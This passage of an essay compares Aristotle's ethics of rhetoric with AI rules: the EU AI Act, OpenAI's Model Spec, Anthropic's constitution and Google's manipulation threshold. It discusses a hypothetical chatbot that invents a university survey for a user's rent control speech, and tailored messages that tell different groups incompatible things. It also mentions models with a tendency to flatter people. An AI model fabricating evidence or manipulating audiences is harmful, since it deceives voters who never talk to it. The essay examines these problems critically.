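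The EU's AI Act deals with this kind of exploitation more narrowly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Poor tenants who are afraid of losing their homes might well qualify. But the ban covers only systems that materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An accurate speech about rents does not obviously distort their behaviour, and it would be hard to show that a vote for rent control was a significant harm. The Areopagus, by contrast, forbade irrelevant speech whether or not it caused harm.

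### An invented statistic

Suppose the chatbot writes that four in ten of the city's tenants lost their homes last year, and cites a university survey that doesn't exist. Like the potter's invented insult, the survey bears on the question, so it can satisfy both Dow's standard and Rapp's. Anyone who bases rules for AI on the proof reading needs a separate rule about honesty.

The neutral reading may exclude slightly more than one would expect. An invented survey is rather like a forged contract. Since Aristotle's speaker uses contracts but does not create them, a neutralist could say that forgery is a different skill from rhetoric. But the speaker could still use the forgery well, so the moral objection has to come from ethics.

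A virtuous speaker would normally refuse as well, but virtue does not guarantee it. Quintilian thought that a good man could mislead a court for a good enough reason. Someone convinced that rent control would save thousands of families from eviction might justify a made-up number in the same way. A company that trained its model to be good would still have to decide whether the model could mislead people for a good enough reason.

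The companies' honesty rules do not fit this case well. Newsroom America reports that under the heading of honesty, the current version of OpenAI's Spec asks the model not to misrepresent its own knowledge, actions or doubts. The user knows the survey is invented, so the chatbot would not be deceiving her, but it would be helping her deceive voters, who never talk to it. Anthropic likewise does not count persuasive writing as lying when a user asks for it, since Claude is not sincerely asserting what it writes. That rule is sensible for a one-sided essay but does not account for the voters. The reason for refusing has to come from other rules, such as those against manipulation or harm to third parties.

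In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). That matters most when a user believes a false figure. It's less clear how it would help when a user wants a figure they know is false. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but with the same requirements of distortion and significant harm, which one false figure in a speech would seldom meet.

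A rule designed for this case would protect the audience as well as the user. The chatbot could argue for one side as forcefully as the facts allow, but it could not present invented claims as fact. It could look for a real eviction figure or leave a gap for the user to fill. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the case for the theories far more than the case against them, which suggests that such a rule would do some good. It would not stop the user from quoting real eviction figures from the worst year on record and leaving out the other years.

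### Rules about the capability itself

The rules discussed so far concern what a model writes, but Google also has one that depends on how persuasive a model can be. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it monitors for severe risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this category and labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

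If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards, test how easily people could get round them and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would have to agree before the model was released. For misuse risks such as manipulation, Google requires these steps only before release outside the company, so it may develop a highly manipulative model and use it internally without them.

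A defender of the neutral reading can accept all of this. A city can guard its weapons without thinking it wrong to know how to make them. But the comparison exposes a weakness in the framework. Under it, Google can consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Every company can make this argument about its competitors, and it becomes easier to make as more of them release powerful models.

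OpenAI has moved in the other direction. It tracked persuasion as one of the risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but dropped that category in April 2025. It planned to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This is closer to the neutral reading, because it limits use rather than ability. The restriction on campaigning could also affect the user with the rent control speeches more than any rule about fear or statistics. If she works for a campaign, it could rule out even two honest and relevant speeches.

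Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well an AI model can manipulate people (its efficacy) and how inclined it is to try (its propensity). The researchers randomly assigned people to a conversation with a model explicitly told to steer them, a conversation with one not explicitly told to, or a comparison condition without AI. They measured people's attitudes before and after, and then their behaviour. Efficacy and propensity resemble Aristotle's capacity and choice, except that a propensity is a tendency, not a deliberate choice. A model could have a strong tendency to flatter people without anyone, including the model, having chosen to manipulate them.

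The table shows what each set of rules limits.

| Rules | Capability | Means | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | Yes: no manipulation, and in the 2025 examples no tailored political persuasion | Only at the extremes, such as recruiting for terrorists |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | No | Yes: emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant | Mainly where the purpose is harmful |
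| Google's safety framework | Yes, but only before release | No | Only through the risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Not for persuasion | Left to the Model Spec | Left to restrictions on political campaigning |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | No | Yes, if they distort behaviour and are likely to do significant harm | Only through the requirement of harm |

None of these rules requires the model to decide whether an ordinary policy such as rent control is a good idea. Most limit the means of persuasion, as the proof reading does, but also require a judgement about harm, which the proof reading leaves to ethics.

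### Who chooses, who answers and who listens

Aristotle's defence of rhetoric assumes a human speaker who chooses what to argue, an opponent who answers him and an audience that hears both in public. AI weakens all three assumptions, some more than others.

Choice is the easiest of these to defend, because somebody asked for the rent control speeches and somebody will deliver them. The user is in much the same position as Athenian litigants who bought speeches from professionals such as Lysias but delivered them themselves and took the consequences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company, developers and users can all give instructions, and that the model should follow those with higher authority when they conflict. If a speech does harm, it should therefore be possible to find out who asked for what.

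This reply is weaker when nobody chose what caused the harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling some models to use plenty of facts made their claims less accurate. A user who gave that instruction in good faith would get a more persuasive speech with more false statements in it, which neither she nor the company would have wanted. Aristotle defines the sophist by his choice, so the speech may deceive people even though neither the user nor the company is a sophist.

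In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, Aristotle observes that lawmakers punish people even for ignorance if they are responsible for it, and that some double the penalty for offences committed while drunk. A company that could have measured how often its model invents facts, but didn't, is responsible in a similar way. This extends the neutral reading without contradicting it, because the blame still falls on people. They can be blamed for carelessness as well as bad purposes, and the builder can be blamed as well as the user.

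The person talking to a model may also not have chosen the side it argues. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it then gives that view to a user who asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows developers this freedom but forbids some forms of intentional deception. The user in this example is the audience, and may know less about why they are hearing that side than an Athenian juror, who knew that the prosecutor wanted a conviction.

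The lack of an opponent is a more serious problem. Aristotle can accept unjust people learning rhetoric partly because he expects truth and justice to win when both sides have capable speakers. If the user reads out her invented survey at a public meeting, a landlord can ask which university carried it out, but no landlord will see it if she sends it to tenants in private messages. A chatbot could add the opposing case itself. A model that is objective by default does something like this, but a user can switch the default off by asking for one side.

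Google also relies on someone rebutting manipulative claims. It recommends moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Like Aristotle's confidence in the truth, this reasoning is reasonable for claims that circulate in public, but a society cannot easily defend itself against messages that only their targets see.

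Personalised messages may also leave no common audience. Athenian jurors all heard the same two speeches. With a chatbot, the user could tell tenants that rent control will stop all increases, and tell small landlords that it will hardly affect them. Each message might seem reasonable to its recipients, and neither group would notice the contradiction. The best argument for OpenAI's refusal to write tailored political messages is that it makes it harder to tell different groups incompatible things. The refusal seemed too strict when the only question was whether the tenants' fear was relevant.

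On the neutral reading, politics governs how citizens may use the art, so a defender of that reading has no general objection to regulating persuasive AI. A city could require campaigns to publish every version of a message they send, so that the landlords could read what the tenants were told and answer it.
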